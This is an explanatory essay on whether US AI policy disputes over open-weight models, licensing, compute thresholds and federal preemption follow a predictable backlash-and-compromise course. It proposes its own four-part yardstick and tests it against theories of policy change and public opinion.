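# Backlash and Compromise in AI Policy: Do Disputes over Open Weights, Licensing and Compute Thresholds Follow a Predictable Course?

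## What is the claimed pattern, and what would count against it?

People who follow AI policy often say its disputes follow a backlash-and-compromise pattern, in which advocates push for a rule, opponents organise against it, and the rule that eventually passes takes substantial elements from both sides. Such a rule is a hybrid settlement.

California's experience makes a pattern of backlash followed by compromise seem plausible. Governor Newsom (2024) vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of large AI models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, a bill on the same subject by the same senator, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) had described as "much narrower than its predecessor". It is harder to establish whether other disputes followed the same course, or whether anyone could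 have predicted that this one would.

### What people are arguing about

Most of the disputes concern frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, though laws define the term differently. A model's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets others use the model through an app or a programming interface. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. Publication can't be reversed, and *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) starts from the point that developers lose control once the weights are out.

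Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Open vs. Closed*, set out the case for and against open release. It can speed up innovation, reduce the dominance of a few large companies and let outside researchers find and help fix flaws. It can also help criminals and hostile states, who can remove a model's safeguards with a little further training. They also warn against treating open models as open-source software, because many carry licences too restrictive for that label and nobody can yet analyse a set of weights as fully as ordinary code.

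The sides on this question became unusually visible in July 2026, when Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, published an open letter urging Washington not to restrict or ban open weights. More than 100 companies signed, according to the Internet Governance Project (2026), and Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, later put the number at over 250. OpenAI and Google signed only after their absence had become the focus of coverage, as Masnick (2026) recounts, and Anthropic, which had never released an open-weight model, did not sign. The dispute also has a national side. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) calls Chinese laboratories the global default for open-weight AI and recommends a legal safe harbour for open weights.

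Licensing means that nobody may train or release a model without government permission, roughly as drug makers need approval before they sell a medicine. Some safety groups have asked for this. Techdirt's *2024*, a hostile review of that year's AI politics, quotes the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, on its aim to "establish a strict licensing regime" and to "clamp down on open-source models". Opponents would rather regulate how AI is used and leave developers free to experiment. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose a third approach, regulating large AI developers as companies, whatever model they are building.

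A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. It is measured in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOPs in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the International AI Safety Report. SB 53's duties, for example, fall on companies that train models above a specified amount of computing power (Tjan, 2025, *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers*). Thresholds appeal because a developer can tell before training starts whether the law will apply, but they have critics on opposing sides. Newsom objected in his veto message that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so a rule for the biggest ones could give the public false comfort. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, who wants stricter rules, complains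 that a company asking for regulation above some threshold has usually exempted everything it already sells.

Preemption is when federal law displaces state law on the same subject. The Trump administration asked Congress for it in March 2026, arguing that a "patchwork" of state rules would make the United States uncompetitive. BISI's *US AI Framework and the Politics of Deregulation* criticizes the plan for containing no binding obligations of its own. The dispute had reached the courts by June, when Pillsbury (2026) noted that the Justice Department had intervened in a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

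The sides change from one dispute to the next. In 2024 Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047 while Anthropic and Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Two years later, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was publishing the company's own legislative proposal for testing frontier models, while executives who had backed Donald Trump's deregulation were calling his crackdown worse than anything Joe Biden had proposed, as Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, reports from Politico. This matters for the pattern because "elements from both sides" means little unless one can identify the sides.

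### Who has claimed a cycle

Several writers hold that technology policy moves in a regular order. They disagree about what the order is.

Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025) describes "a common reform cycle". Advocates promote the benefits of a new tool, as they did with cars, television and the internet. Problems then pile up, the public demands intervention, and policymakers respond with new oversight. This backlash is against the technology, whereas the resistance that mattered in California was to the rule. The cycle ends in regulation and includes no bargain. As evidence, the article cites a 2025 survey in which 72% of US adults had concerns about AI. It also asserts that the pattern has recurred many times, but it does not work through a case.

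The Center for AI Policy's *Congress Cannot Wait for Other Legislatures To Lead on AI* (2025) works through cases of what it calls a "predictable cycle in technology governance". The cycle has four phases: the federal government notices a problem, its bills stall, Europe or Britain legislates, and then states such as California step in. Privacy fits well, since Europe's data protection regulation took effect in 2018 and California passed its own privacy law the same year. Net neutrality, the rule that internet providers may not block or slow traffic, fits badly. The Center's own account says California acted because the federal regulator had repealed an existing rule, and it mentions no foreign law.

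An older claim of a predictable course led to the opposite advice. Grady and Castro (2023), in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, describe a "predictable" Tech Panic Cycle with four stages: a quiet beginning, rising panic, deflating fears and moving on. Their cases are printed novels, recorded music and film, and they advise putting regulation of generative AI on hold until the fear passes. The Center for AI Policy also thought its cycle predictable, but concluded that Congress should legislate at once.

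In 1942 the American Federation of Musicians, fearing that records would put players out of work, barred its members from recording. Public opinion turned against the union, a Senate committee held a hearing, and the union wound down the ban in return for royalties. Grady and Castro treat this case as a panic that deflated, but the same events could also be read as backlash followed by compromise.

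Dean Ball is a policy analyst who has also worked in the White House's science office. In *Leviathan Waking*, Ball (2026) imagines a country with a large drug industry and no drug regulator, whose government panics over a few hospital cases and bans a valuable medicine indefinitely. "In a matter of weeks" the country goes from a system far too lax to one that nearly all experts find absurdly strict. The parable is about June 2026, when Anthropic released a model called Fable and officials learnt of a jailbreak, a way round some of its safeguards. They demanded that Anthropic withdraw the model. When Anthropic did not comply, the government imposed export controls that forced the company to take the model offline for everyone. Ball stresses how little of this is on the record. His parable describes a swing from one extreme towards the other, but no compromise between the two sides.

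None of these writers describes proposal, opposition and hybrid settlement as a single sequence, though some describe parts of it. In Techdirt's review of 2024, "AI panic" provokes a backlash, and Bateman and colleagues, writing in July 2024, thought the open and closed camps had begun to converge. Two years later the industry was signing letters against a ban. Slater probably comes nearest to describing the full sequence. In recent California debates, he writes, open-source developers noticed where bills wrongly assumed that one company controls a product from start to finish, told lawmakers, and won changes without defeating the safety goals. But he credits this result to participants with technical and legal expertise, which he warns is scarce, so his account gives no reason to expect the same result where nobody takes part.

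### A yardstick

With so many versions in circulation, the claim needs pinning down before anyone looks at cases. The yardstick that follows is this reference's own, and other reasonable ones are possible. A dispute followed the backlash-and-compromise pattern if all of these held, in this order:

- (a) Someone made an identifiable proposal, with a text, a sponsor and a date.
- (b) New or enlarged organised opposition formed, and aimed at that proposal.
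- (c) A government adopted a rule that contains substantial elements from both sides.
- (d) The rule survived for two years, or through a change of government.

Condition (b) is meant to distinguish a backlash from standing disagreement. New coalitions, new money, or groups that had not previously taken an interest in AI would count, but a trade association that opposes every bill on its subject with the same staff and the same letter would not.

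A workable check for (c) is whether each side can point to a provision that it asked for and the other side resisted. A preamble praising innovation would not count.

Casual versions of the claim leave out the last condition, and the events of June 2026 show why it matters. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on frontier models. Federal agencies would get access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before developers released them to other trusted partners, as safety advocates wanted. The order also contained what K&L Gates' *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026) describes as an explicit prohibition on mandatory licensing, which the industry wanted. That evening, the outcome would have counted as a clear hybrid settlement. Ten days later the Commerce Department put mandatory export controls on two Anthropic models, and on 30 June it lifted them. Transformer's *Washington made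 a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that the administration had "effectively established a licensing regime". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) agreed, and added that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence.

Two years is a judgement call, based on the length of one Congress, which gives opponents a full chance at repeal. A rule can be amended and still pass, as long as each side keeps something substantial in it. *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) argues that changing the rules as understanding improves is "a crucial feature" of regulating anything that keeps changing, and SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates every year (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*,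 2025). A rule fails if one side loses its share, or if a new government repeals the whole rule, as Trump did with Biden's executive order on AI.

Strictly applied, (d) leaves the best-known example undecided, because SB 53 was fourteen months old in December 2026. Federal measures face a test in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, expects this to change the debate over who writes the rules.

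### Other courses a dispute can take

A dispute that fails the yardstick has still gone somewhere, and it helps to know the alternatives beforehand.

Policy can drift steadily in one direction, with one side winning repeatedly. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI deregulation sweeps both sides of the Atlantic* describes such a drift, with Washington trying to displace state laws without a federal framework ready to replace them while the European Union scaled back its AI Act. The American half of that account has looked weaker since the export controls of June 2026.

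Policy can also swing repeatedly and never settle. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the government's "flip-flopping" over Anthropic's models and raises the concern that it confuses markets and puts off investors. Such swings are easy to mistake for the claimed pattern because policy passes through a middle position each time, but the pattern requires it to stay there.

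The third possibility is stalemate, and Congress is the obvious candidate. The Center for AI Policy describes years of hearings and many bills, with no consensus on any of them. It also suggests that delay can suit the companies because they expect to negotiate weaker laws whenever Congress does act. A stalemate can involve plenty of organised opposition, but it produces no adopted rule, so it fails at (c).

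Finally, something outside the dispute can change it. *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk* traces the push behind the June order to Mythos, an Anthropic model that was markedly better than its predecessors at finding security holes in software. The Internet Governance Project gives a similar account of the open-weights dispute, in which a run of strong Chinese releases preceded the talk of a ban and the industry's letter against one. If these accounts are right, product launches moved policy, and watching how advocates and opponents behaved the year before would not have helped anyone predict the change.

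Real disputes mix these. An outside event may produce the proposal that then draws a backlash, and a state may act because Congress is deadlocked. The result also depends on the start and end dates chosen, as the ten days after 2 June show, so those dates have to be set before reaching a verdict.

### The trap

Most lawmaking involves bargaining. Bills usually change before they become law, and the people who object to them usually get something, so we should expect a mixed outcome even without a backlash.

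If the pattern is stated loosely, any outcome fits it. A bill that passes with amendments counts as the compromise, a governor's veto counts as backlash with the compromise still to come, and a later repeal counts as the start of a new cycle. Events can easily be made to fit in this way. The musicians' recording ban, for example, has also been used as evidence for a theory in which fear simply fades. A pattern that fits every outcome gives advocates no reason to expect one over another, and those who believe in it may concede early in the hope of a settlement that never comes.

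Some outcomes would count against the claim once the measure is fixed. A proposal might pass nearly intact despite heavy new opposition, or fail and never return. A hybrid might collapse within months. The choice of disputes also matters, because people remember the bills that returned in a milder form and forget the ones that never got a hearing.

The most damaging finding would be that proposals which provoked no new opposition ended in mixed rules about as often as those that did. The backlash would then have contributed nothing to the result, even if every famous case met all four conditions.

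## What do theories of policy change predict?

Since the 1970s, political scientists have built theories of how policy changes, mostly with pollution, nuclear power, transport or public spending in mind. Five of them come up often in arguments about technology, but none of the five predicts the full pattern of backlash and compromise. Some predict that policy will advance and then retreat for reasons unrelated to organised opposition, and such a retreat is easy to mistake for a backlash.

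### Attention that rises and fades

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in how Americans respond to domestic problems. Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018), a blog post, reproduces much of the argument. For years, only experts and interest groups worry about a problem. Then dramatic events alarm the public, who feel sure government can solve it quickly. People gradually learn what a solution would cost, and that the problem often comes from arrangements that benefit millions of them. Drivers, for example, want to keep the cars that cause smog. Some people get discouraged, others feel threatened or bored, and by then another issue has usually arrived. The problem moves into a "twilight realm", where it gets less attention apart from occasional revivals of interest.

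The agencies and programmes that government creates at the peak of public interest usually outlive that interest. Downs cited the Office of Economic Opportunity, which was created for the War on Poverty and kept running after poverty had faded as a public issue. He therefore expected a problem that had been through the cycle to get more attention, on average, than one the public had never discovered. Grady and Castro's Tech Panic Cycle doesn't include this lasting effect, since in their account the fear passes and society moves on. If Downs is right, anyone who wants lasting rules on AI should act while the public is alarmed.

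In Downs's theory, the stages always come in the same order but vary in length. He thought a problem goes through them only if it hurts a minority, usually under 15% of the population, comes from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and is not exciting or no longer is. AI's harms so far probably meet the first two conditions, but the steady arrival of new models keeps the subject exciting. Downs's conditions therefore give little reason to expect interest in AI to fade soon.

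Peters and Hogwood's *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) looked for the cycle in the structure of the US government. They recorded 2,071 cases in which the federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation between March 1933 and July 1982, and sorted them by policy area and decade. Almost every area had a clear peak decade, and the peaks came at different times: public works and agriculture in the 1930s, defence in the 1940s, welfare and transport in the 1960s, energy and health in the 1970s. They then compared the peaks with 79 Gallup polls that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. In seven of twelve areas, government activity peaked in the same decade as public concern. In four it peaked a decade later, and in welfare it peaked before public concern.

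Finding a peak decade isn't much evidence of a cycle, because any count that varies over five decades has one. The peak decade also held 67% of events for the environment but only 29% for natural resources, where activity was almost as high in the 1930s. Peters and Hogwood report that activity averaged 66% more after the peak than before it in the five areas they compared, which fits Downs's claim about what remains after the peak. But their "1930s" covers less than seven years and their "1970s" more than twelve, which probably inflates the later counts.

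They found that a burst of activity was usually followed by succession, their word for replacing an organisation with another aimed at similar problems. In commerce, successions made up 38% of events in the 1930s and 76% in the 1940s. One reason they give is that governments make mistakes when they do a lot in a short time, and then have to reorganise. So a second, different version of a policy can appear even if nobody organised against the first.

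Studies of media coverage give mixed support for Downs's cycle. Holt and Barkemeyer (2012) found that coverage of climate change went through a series of Downs-like cycles, while coverage of sustainable development rose in steps and didn't fall back. Gupta and Jenkins-Smith (2015) discuss other objections: that Downs ignored how one issue can raise or suppress attention to another, used too many stages, and neglected how new institutions sustain attention. The last objection seems a little harsh, given what he wrote about the Office of Economic Opportunity.

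### Long calm and sudden change

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones observed that most policies barely change for long periods while a few change a great deal very quickly. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a name borrowed from evolutionary biology. Cairney (2011) explains the mechanism in *Punctuated Equilibrium*. Senior politicians can't attend to everything, so they leave most subjects to officials and the few interest groups that deal with them. These officials and groups keep control partly because outsiders stay away from subjects that look technical, dull or already solved. Baumgartner and Jones call this arrangement a policy monopoly.

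Outsiders can break the monopoly by persuading people to see the subject differently. They can also take it somewhere more sympathetic, such as a court, a legislative committee or another level of government, as advocates did when they gave up on Congress and went to Sacramento. The theory calls this venue shopping. Each step makes the next easier, because attention brings in new venues and new venues bring in people with other ways of describing the problem. Eventually the subject reaches senior politicians, who handle only a few issues at a time, and policy can then change fast. According to Cairney, this process destroyed or radically altered closed groups in American policy fields including tobacco, pesticides, airlines, trucking and nuclear power.

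Punctuated equilibrium theory has no stage at which the two sides compromise. When a policy monopoly collapses, another may replace it, based on a different understanding of the problem. Stability can also come from political forces that cancel each other out, which is the closest the theory gets to a compromise. Cairney warns against treating a punctuation as a single event, because one event can start a long process and stability may not return for a very long time. The theory may not fit AI policy yet, because the field was young when the disputes began and it's unclear which established group of insiders had a monopoly to lose.

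The strongest evidence for punctuated equilibrium comes from the sizes of policy changes, regardless of when they happened. Jones (2003) opens with the Social Security reforms that President Truman signed in August 1950, which raised old-age benefits by 77% and turned a small programme into a permanent part of American policy. If governments adjusted smoothly to events, the sizes of policy changes would roughly follow a bell curve, and jumps this large would almost never happen. Jones fitted curves to several kinds of government change. A double-exponential curve, which has a sharp peak and thicker tails than a bell curve, was the best fit for all of them except budgets, which followed a Paretian curve, or power law, with even thicker tails.

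The two curves differ in how fast large changes become rare. Suppose changes above 20% are a quarter as common as changes above 10%. Changes above 40% are then a quarter as common as changes above 20% under a power law, but a sixteenth as common under a double-exponential curve.

*Punctuated-Equilibrium Theory* (True, Jones and Baumgartner) attributes most of the pattern to institutional friction, the resistance that procedures add when a political system turns public priorities into policy. Friction holds back change until the pressure is large, and then a lot of change happens at once. The claim that budget changes follow a power law has since weakened. Researchers had usually tested it by plotting the data on logarithmic scales and checking by eye for a straight line. *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods* (Fatke, Breunig and Jones, 2020), cowritten by Bryan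 Jones, who helped found the theory, shows that data without a power law can pass that check. The paper's stricter test cast doubt on the power law in budgets, and it concludes that theories resting on the power law need revisiting.

The distribution of yearly budget changes does not indicate when large changes will happen, because shuffling the changes into a random order would leave it the same. A researcher could be right about how often large changes happen over fifty years and still be unable to predict whether next year will bring one, or which bill it would involve.

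### Coalitions and windows

Paul Sabatier's advocacy coalition framework, from the late 1980s, focuses on coalitions, which Howlett and colleagues (2016) describe as people who share beliefs and promote particular definitions of problems and ways of solving them. A coalition can include officials, researchers and journalists as well as lobbyists. Sabatier ranked their beliefs by how hard they are to shift. Basic values hardly ever change. Beliefs about the policy field, which in AI might include the view that government should approve models before release, change rarely. Coalitions compromise more easily on details such as a reporting deadline or the size of a compute threshold. Sabatier therefore expected concessions on details while the main dispute continued, and he advised studying policy over a decade or more.

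A large shift usually requires an outside event, such as a change of government or an economic crisis. Later versions of the framework add negotiated agreement as another route. Agreement becomes likely when both coalitions find the present situation intolerable, neither sees a better chance elsewhere, and a broker they both trust brings them together. Of the five theories, this one comes closest to predicting a hybrid settlement. But the conditions are hard to meet, because a side that expects to win in the next Congress or in another state has little reason to settle.

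The framework also predicts that allies will stay allies for years, but alliances in AI disputes have looked looser. Elon Musk cautiously backed SB 1047, for example, but his company later sued over Colorado's discrimination law. A defender could reply that catastrophic risk and discrimination are separate fields with separate coalitions, or that a company's position on one bill is a detail rather than a conviction. That may be right, but it makes the framework hard to test on the seven years of AI policy since 2019.

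John Kingdon's theory of policy windows, published in 1984, is based on a study of health and transport policy in Washington. He described problems, solutions and politics as three largely separate streams. Problems gain attention when events expose them, and can lose it again. Specialists develop and discuss solutions, often before anyone has noticed a problem they could solve. Politics shifts with elections, the public mood and changes of personnel. A policy window opens when the three streams line up, and a policy entrepreneur, someone committed to a proposal and able to get a hearing, has to connect them before it closes.

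Kingdon's account explains how a proposal can go nowhere for years and then pass in weeks. Beyond that, it predicts no fixed order of events and no particular outcome, because what passes depends on which proposal is available at the time. Its practical lesson is to have a draft ready. Critics doubt that the account as a whole is falsifiable. The executive order of 2 June 2026 fits it well: Anthropic's Mythos model supplied the problem, safety advocates already wanted government access to frontier models, and the White House was willing to act. If the White House had dropped the order, one could have explained that equally well by saying that political conditions weren't right.

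### The thermostat

Christopher Wlezien's thermostat is the only one of the five precise enough to calculate with. Soroka and Wlezien (2004), in *Degrees of Democracy*, start from the idea that the public's demand for more of a policy equals the level it prefers minus the level it gets:

R = P* − P

Here R is the demand for more, P* is the preferred level and P is the actual level. If people want more defence spending, R is positive. When the government raises spending, R shrinks, though nobody has changed their mind. If spending rises past the preferred level, R turns negative and the public asks for less. Pollsters seldom measure P*, since few people could name their ideal defence budget, but they can measure R by asking whether the government spends too much or too little.

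Policy then responds to demand. Wlezien and Soroka (2012), in *Political Institutions and the Opinion–Policy Link*, model each year's change in policy as depending on R in the year before, along with party control and other influences. Without the other influences, the equation is:

P(t) = P(t−1) + k × R(t−1)

The strength of the government's response is k. If P* = 10, k = 0.5 and policy starts at 0, it moves to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75, closing half the remaining gap each time and never passing 10.

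One more period of delay changes the result. Suppose legislators act on old polls and their laws take a while to bite, so that the move to the next period responds to the gap one period before the current one:

P(t+1) = P(t) + k × R(t−1)

The numbers below are illustrative and don't measure any real policy. In this example, P* stays at 10 throughout, and policy was already at 0 in the period before the start.

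| Period | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, k = 0.2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5.6 | 6.8 | 7.7 | 8.3 | 8.8 |
| Policy, k = 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 11.25 | 10 | 9.4 |
| Policy, k = 1 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

When k = 0.5, policy reaches the level people want in period 2, so R is zero. But the next change responds to demand in period 1, when policy stood at 5 and people wanted 5 more, so policy rises by another 2.5, to 12.5. It stays there for one period because R was zero in period 2, and then begins to fall.

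In this example, delay alone causes the overshoot and the retreat. Nobody changes their mind or organises. Someone following it through headlines would probably still describe an ambitious law, a backlash and a settlement near the middle. Condition (b) of the yardstick is meant to catch cases like this.

The strength of the response, k, matters as much as the delay. In this equation, policy overshoots whenever k is larger than one quarter. With k = 0.2 it rises gradually towards 10 and stays below it, and with k = 1 it swings between 0 and 20 forever. The same mechanism can therefore produce steady drift, swings that die out or swings that continue indefinitely. Predicting which will happen requires knowing k and the delay in advance, and AI policy is too new for researchers to estimate either.

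Soroka and Wlezien found that the thermostatic model held for public spending in the United States, Britain and Canada, at least in fields that voters care about, and their later study of 17 countries also supported it. But the model requires the public to notice what government does. Wlezien and Soroka argue that federalism makes this harder, because people have more trouble telling what each government is doing when several act at once. American AI policy seems likely to cause this confusion, since Washington and several states are pursuing conflicting policies. Results may matter too. Johnson and colleagues (2005) compared US states and found that environmental policy reduced public concern when water pollution improved.

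Coggins, Stimson and colleagues (*Beyond the Thermostat*, 2018) doubt that voters follow policy closely enough to respond to it directly. They argue that people know which party holds the White House and infer the direction of policy from that. They cite Barack Obama's health reform, which the public saw as decisively liberal although its central feature came from the conservative Heritage Foundation. If they are right, opinion should move against the president's party, but only on issues where the parties regularly take opposite sides.

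Coggins and colleagues examined this using long series of survey questions, measuring whether opinion moved towards or away from the president's party each year. On 20 of 21 party issues it moved away on average, though only about half of those results were statistically significant. Opinion on regulating business moved away by about 0.4 points a year. Among ten issues without steady party conflict, four moved away, none of them significantly. Opinion on science and technology moved towards the president's party by about 1.5 points a year. Support for equal rights for black people, women and gay people rose over the decades whoever was in power. The researchers sorted the issues by their own judgment and present the results more as illustrations of a pattern than as formal tests.

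### Where the theories disagree

| Theory | Order of events | Timing | End point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue-attention cycle | Alarm, enthusiasm, realisation of cost, fading interest | Stages vary in length | Low attention, with new agencies still in place |
| Punctuated equilibrium | Long calm, then rapid change | Unpredictable | A new arrangement, possibly after years of upheaval |
| Advocacy coalitions | Concessions on details, with large shifts after a shock | A decade or more | One coalition prevails, or a broker arranges a deal |
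| Policy windows | A solution waits for a problem and a political opening | Short and unpredictable | Whichever proposal was ready |
| Thermostat | Government acts, then demand for more falls | Depends on delay and strength of response | Close to what the public prefers |

The theories' most interesting disagreement is about where policy ends up. In the thermostatic model, policy settles near the public's preferred level, which need not lie between the positions of the organised sides. If the public wanted stricter AI rules than both the companies and the main safety groups, policy would end up stricter than any bargain between them, and condition (c) would fail because neither side would have resisted the other's provisions and lost. Under the coalition framework, a mixed result depends on a deadlock that hurts both sides. Under Kingdon's theory, a mixed result would happen by chance, depending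 on which draft was ready. None of the five theories requires organised resistance to a rule, which the political scientist Eric Patashnik covers in a separate theory.

### A pendulum for open-source AI

Liao and Zhang (2026), of Tongji University in Shanghai, apply punctuated equilibrium to open-source AI, combining it with the theory that policy emerges from competing interest groups. They call the result a Pendulum Model, which is meant to identify the right regulatory policy as conditions change. They find that US practice matches the model closely and has reached an equilibrium among competing interests, while European practice departs from it. They argue that the European Union therefore missed a "golden window" for technological advancement. They advise China to favour incentives while keeping risks under control, and to leave room in its rules for later swings.

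This is a weak test of whether disputes follow a predictable course, because it covers only two Western jurisdictions and the model fits only one of them. Liao and Zhang treat the European mismatch as Europe's mistake, which is reasonable if the model describes what governments ought to do. If the model is supposed to predict what they will do, the mismatch counts against it. The American fit also looks weaker after the reversals of June 2026, which can be described as a pendulum but are hard to call an equilibrium.

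### Has American opinion behaved like a thermostat?

To test the thermostatic model on AI, pollsters would need to ask whether government should do more or less about AI, using the same words before and after a policy change. The most quoted figures come from other questions. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, AP-NORC (October 2026) found that 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. That question is about the technology's speed, and someone could think AI is moving too fast and still distrust any government attempt to slow it. The 2025 survey that Brookings cited was about concerns, so its figure can't be compared with this one to find a trend.

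Even so, the dates allow a rough comparison. Federal policy moved towards deregulation in 2025, so the thermostatic model predicts that demand for regulation rose that year. Policy moved sharply towards control in June 2026, and demand should then have eased. Four months later, nearly two thirds of adults still thought AI was developing too fast, which doesn't suggest that it had. This is weak evidence against the model, because the government had lifted the export controls by the end of June, so policy may have finished the summer about where it started. Few voters may have followed the episode, too.

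The party version of the theory gives a clearer prediction. Majorities of Democrats and Republicans agree that AI is moving too fast, so the parties probably haven't yet given voters opposing cues on that question. In Coggins and colleagues' data, opinion on such issues doesn't turn against whoever is president. This could change if Democrats use their control of Congress from January 2027 to make AI regulation a party cause. AI would then become more like business regulation, where opinion has moved against the president's party, and less like science funding, where it hasn't.

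Another possibility is that events have changed what people want, so that P*, the public's preferred level of regulation, has risen. Coggins and colleagues call this absolute change and expect it to last through changes of government. It would also weaken the case for expecting a retreat from strict AI rules. In the worked example, policy falls back because it has passed a fixed target. If P* is rising, policy could tighten for years without passing it. Repeating one question about regulation in identical words from January 2027 onwards would distinguish these explanations better than more polls about worry.

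## What turns opposition into a backlash?

Almost every new rule has opponents, but only some of them organise well enough to threaten it. Patashnik (2022) tries to explain the difference in *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State*, which defines a policy backlash as widely noticed resistance to a change, or attempted change, in existing policy. Voters, protesters, interest groups and politicians can all take part. He finds that backlashes are rarely wholly spontaneous or wholly staged, and some threatening policies provoke no reaction.

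### Motive, means and opening

In *Countermobilization*, Patashnik (2023) argues that policies provoke backlashes when they impose losses, overreach or challenge arrangements people are strongly attached to. Losses that fall on a small group are especially likely to provoke one, because each member has a good reason to fight. But people can be strongly attached to something as minor as a driving habit. In the 1970s the US government required new cars to have a device that stopped them from starting until the occupants buckled their seatbelts. Drivers hated it, and Congress banned the requirement in 1974, with no compromise.

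To act on a motive, a group also needs an opening in the political system and means such as money, members and staff. In her review of Patashnik's book, SoRelle (2025) notes that the United States offers many openings, which make venue shopping easy. She also points out that these three conditions closely resemble those Sidney Tarrow proposed for social movements in 1994. She credits Patashnik with adding the link from a policy's design to the grievance.

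Patashnik also studied policies that drew no backlash, because without them he could not tell whether the three conditions make any difference. SoRelle's review mentions three of these policies: air traffic control deregulation, the rescue of the savings and loan industry, and the extension of welfare benefits to people with felony drug convictions. The savings and loan companies were mortgage lenders, and hundreds of them failed in the 1980s at great cost to taxpayers. Patashnik lists the later Wall Street bailouts among the policies that did provoke a backlash. Both rescues spent public money on troubled lenders, so a loss to taxpayers can't be enough by itself to cause one. The difference was probably whether anyone was ready to organise the anger.

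Explaining a backlash by motive, means and opening is hard to test, because anyone who knows how a case ended can usually find the condition that was missing. A fair test would have to score all three before the outcome was known.

### What a newspaper count can measure

To see whether backlashes have become more common, Patashnik coded 1,932 *New York Times* articles from 1960 to 2019 that mentioned "backlash" in connection with domestic policy. Five years account for 29% of the articles: 1964 (171), 1966 (131), 2017 (102), 2016 (98) and 2019 (67). The other 55 years average about 25 articles each. In the 1960s the word appeared mostly in stories about civil rights. By the 2010s it had spread to health care, trade, immigration and other fields, and most of the backlashes in the articles came from conservatives. Patashnik attributes the spread to polarised parties, unsettling cultural change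 and a federal government active in many more areas.

He calls the count a "rough indicator", which seems right. It counts articles, so one long fight over a health law can add more to it than a dozen short ones. It also depends on how fashionable the word is, and "white backlash" became a political catchphrase in the year of the highest count. Journalists can also apply the word too widely. Good Authority, a site where political scientists explain current events, argues that much of the supposed backlash against immigration concerns only unauthorised immigration and disorder at the border.

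The larger gap is that the count leaves out new policies that nobody resisted, so it can't give the share of policies that provoke a backlash. If government makes rules in more fields and the same share of those rules meets resistance, the number of backlashes will rise. The count also doesn't record how each fight ended, so it provides no evidence on whether backlashes end in settlements, which is the other half of the claimed pattern.

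### How much the word should cover

SoRelle admires the book but has doubts about its definition of backlash. She questions whether the term should describe patients who organise over the cost of their health insurance, or interest groups that mobilise to avoid losing resources, since political scientists already have theories for such ordinary politics. She suggests keeping the word for people who fear a loss of status. Her clearest example is the conservative campaign in North Carolina against anti-discrimination protections for transgender people, because those protections took no money or benefits from the campaigners.

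In their 2020 work on backlash across several countries, Karen Alter and Michael Zürn also define the term more strictly than Patashnik does. They require a backlash to aim at restoring an earlier state of affairs, adopt goals or tactics outside normal politics, and enter mainstream public debate.

Whether AI policy has had a backlash depends on which of these definitions is used. Companies that fight a rule because it costs them money easily meet Patashnik's definition. They fail SoRelle's, and they would probably fail Alter and Zürn's, since lobbying and attack advertising are normal politics in the United States. Condition (b) of the yardstick falls somewhere between, because it does not depend on status but does require new or enlarged organisation.

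Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver (2014) describe a slower process, self-undermining feedback, in which a policy erodes its own support after adoption. The policy may impose unforeseen losses on groups able to organise, politicians may win votes by emphasising those losses, or new alternatives may make the policy look worse. The laws on frontier models are probably too young for the first two. The third needs less time, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate companies instead of models is the kind of alternative that could make these laws look worse. A law that changed for this reason might end up as a mixture even if nobody had campaigned against it at the start.

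### Who pays, and who has the money

Rules on frontier models create an almost textbook motive to resist them. The costs fall on the few developers able to train such models and on their investors, while the benefit, a lower chance of catastrophe, is spread across everyone and barely noticeable to any one person.

The opposition gained the means to influence elections in August 2025 with Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Sataua (2026) reports from federal filings in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Citation Needed, Molly White's newsletter, describes the network's main aim as a single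 federal framework that would override stronger state rules. Leading the Future says it supports regulation but wants Congress to take the lead, as Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) report in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*.

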